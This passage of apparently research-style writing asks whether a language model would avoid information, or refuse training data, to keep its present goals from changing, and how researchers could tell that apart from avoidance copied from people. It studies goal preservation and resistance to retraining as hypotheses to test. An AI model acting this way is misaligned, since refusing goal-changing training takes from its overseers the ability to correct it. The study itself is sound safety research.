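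A model would have its own reason to avoid information if it had goals, expected the information to change them, and judged that change by its present goals. It wouldn't need to have seen a human avoid anything. The argument for goal preservation would also apply to a machine trained only on chess games, if it had such goals and could foresee the change. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) describes a similar case in economics, in which a person may choose to stay ignorant if he foresees that his preferences may change before he acts.

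If a model had copied avoidance from people, it should avoid information in the situations where they do, even when the information couldn't change its goals. It might not click a free button to reveal information, because people often don't, but read the same information when it was shown by default. A model protecting its goals should read embarrassing or burdensome facts that wouldn't change those goals, and refuse pleasant ones that would. It should also keep refusing when the information was shown by default, if the effort of avoiding it was small compared with what the model expected to lose by looking.

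A model might learn from stories about people who protect their convictions and act like them without working out what a change would mean for its own goals. Researchers could test for this by describing a threat to the model's goals that no human would face, such as a choice of training data that would change how it answered future users. Even if a model copied the 40 percent of people who don't look, that would not be evidence that it had a reason to refuse that data.
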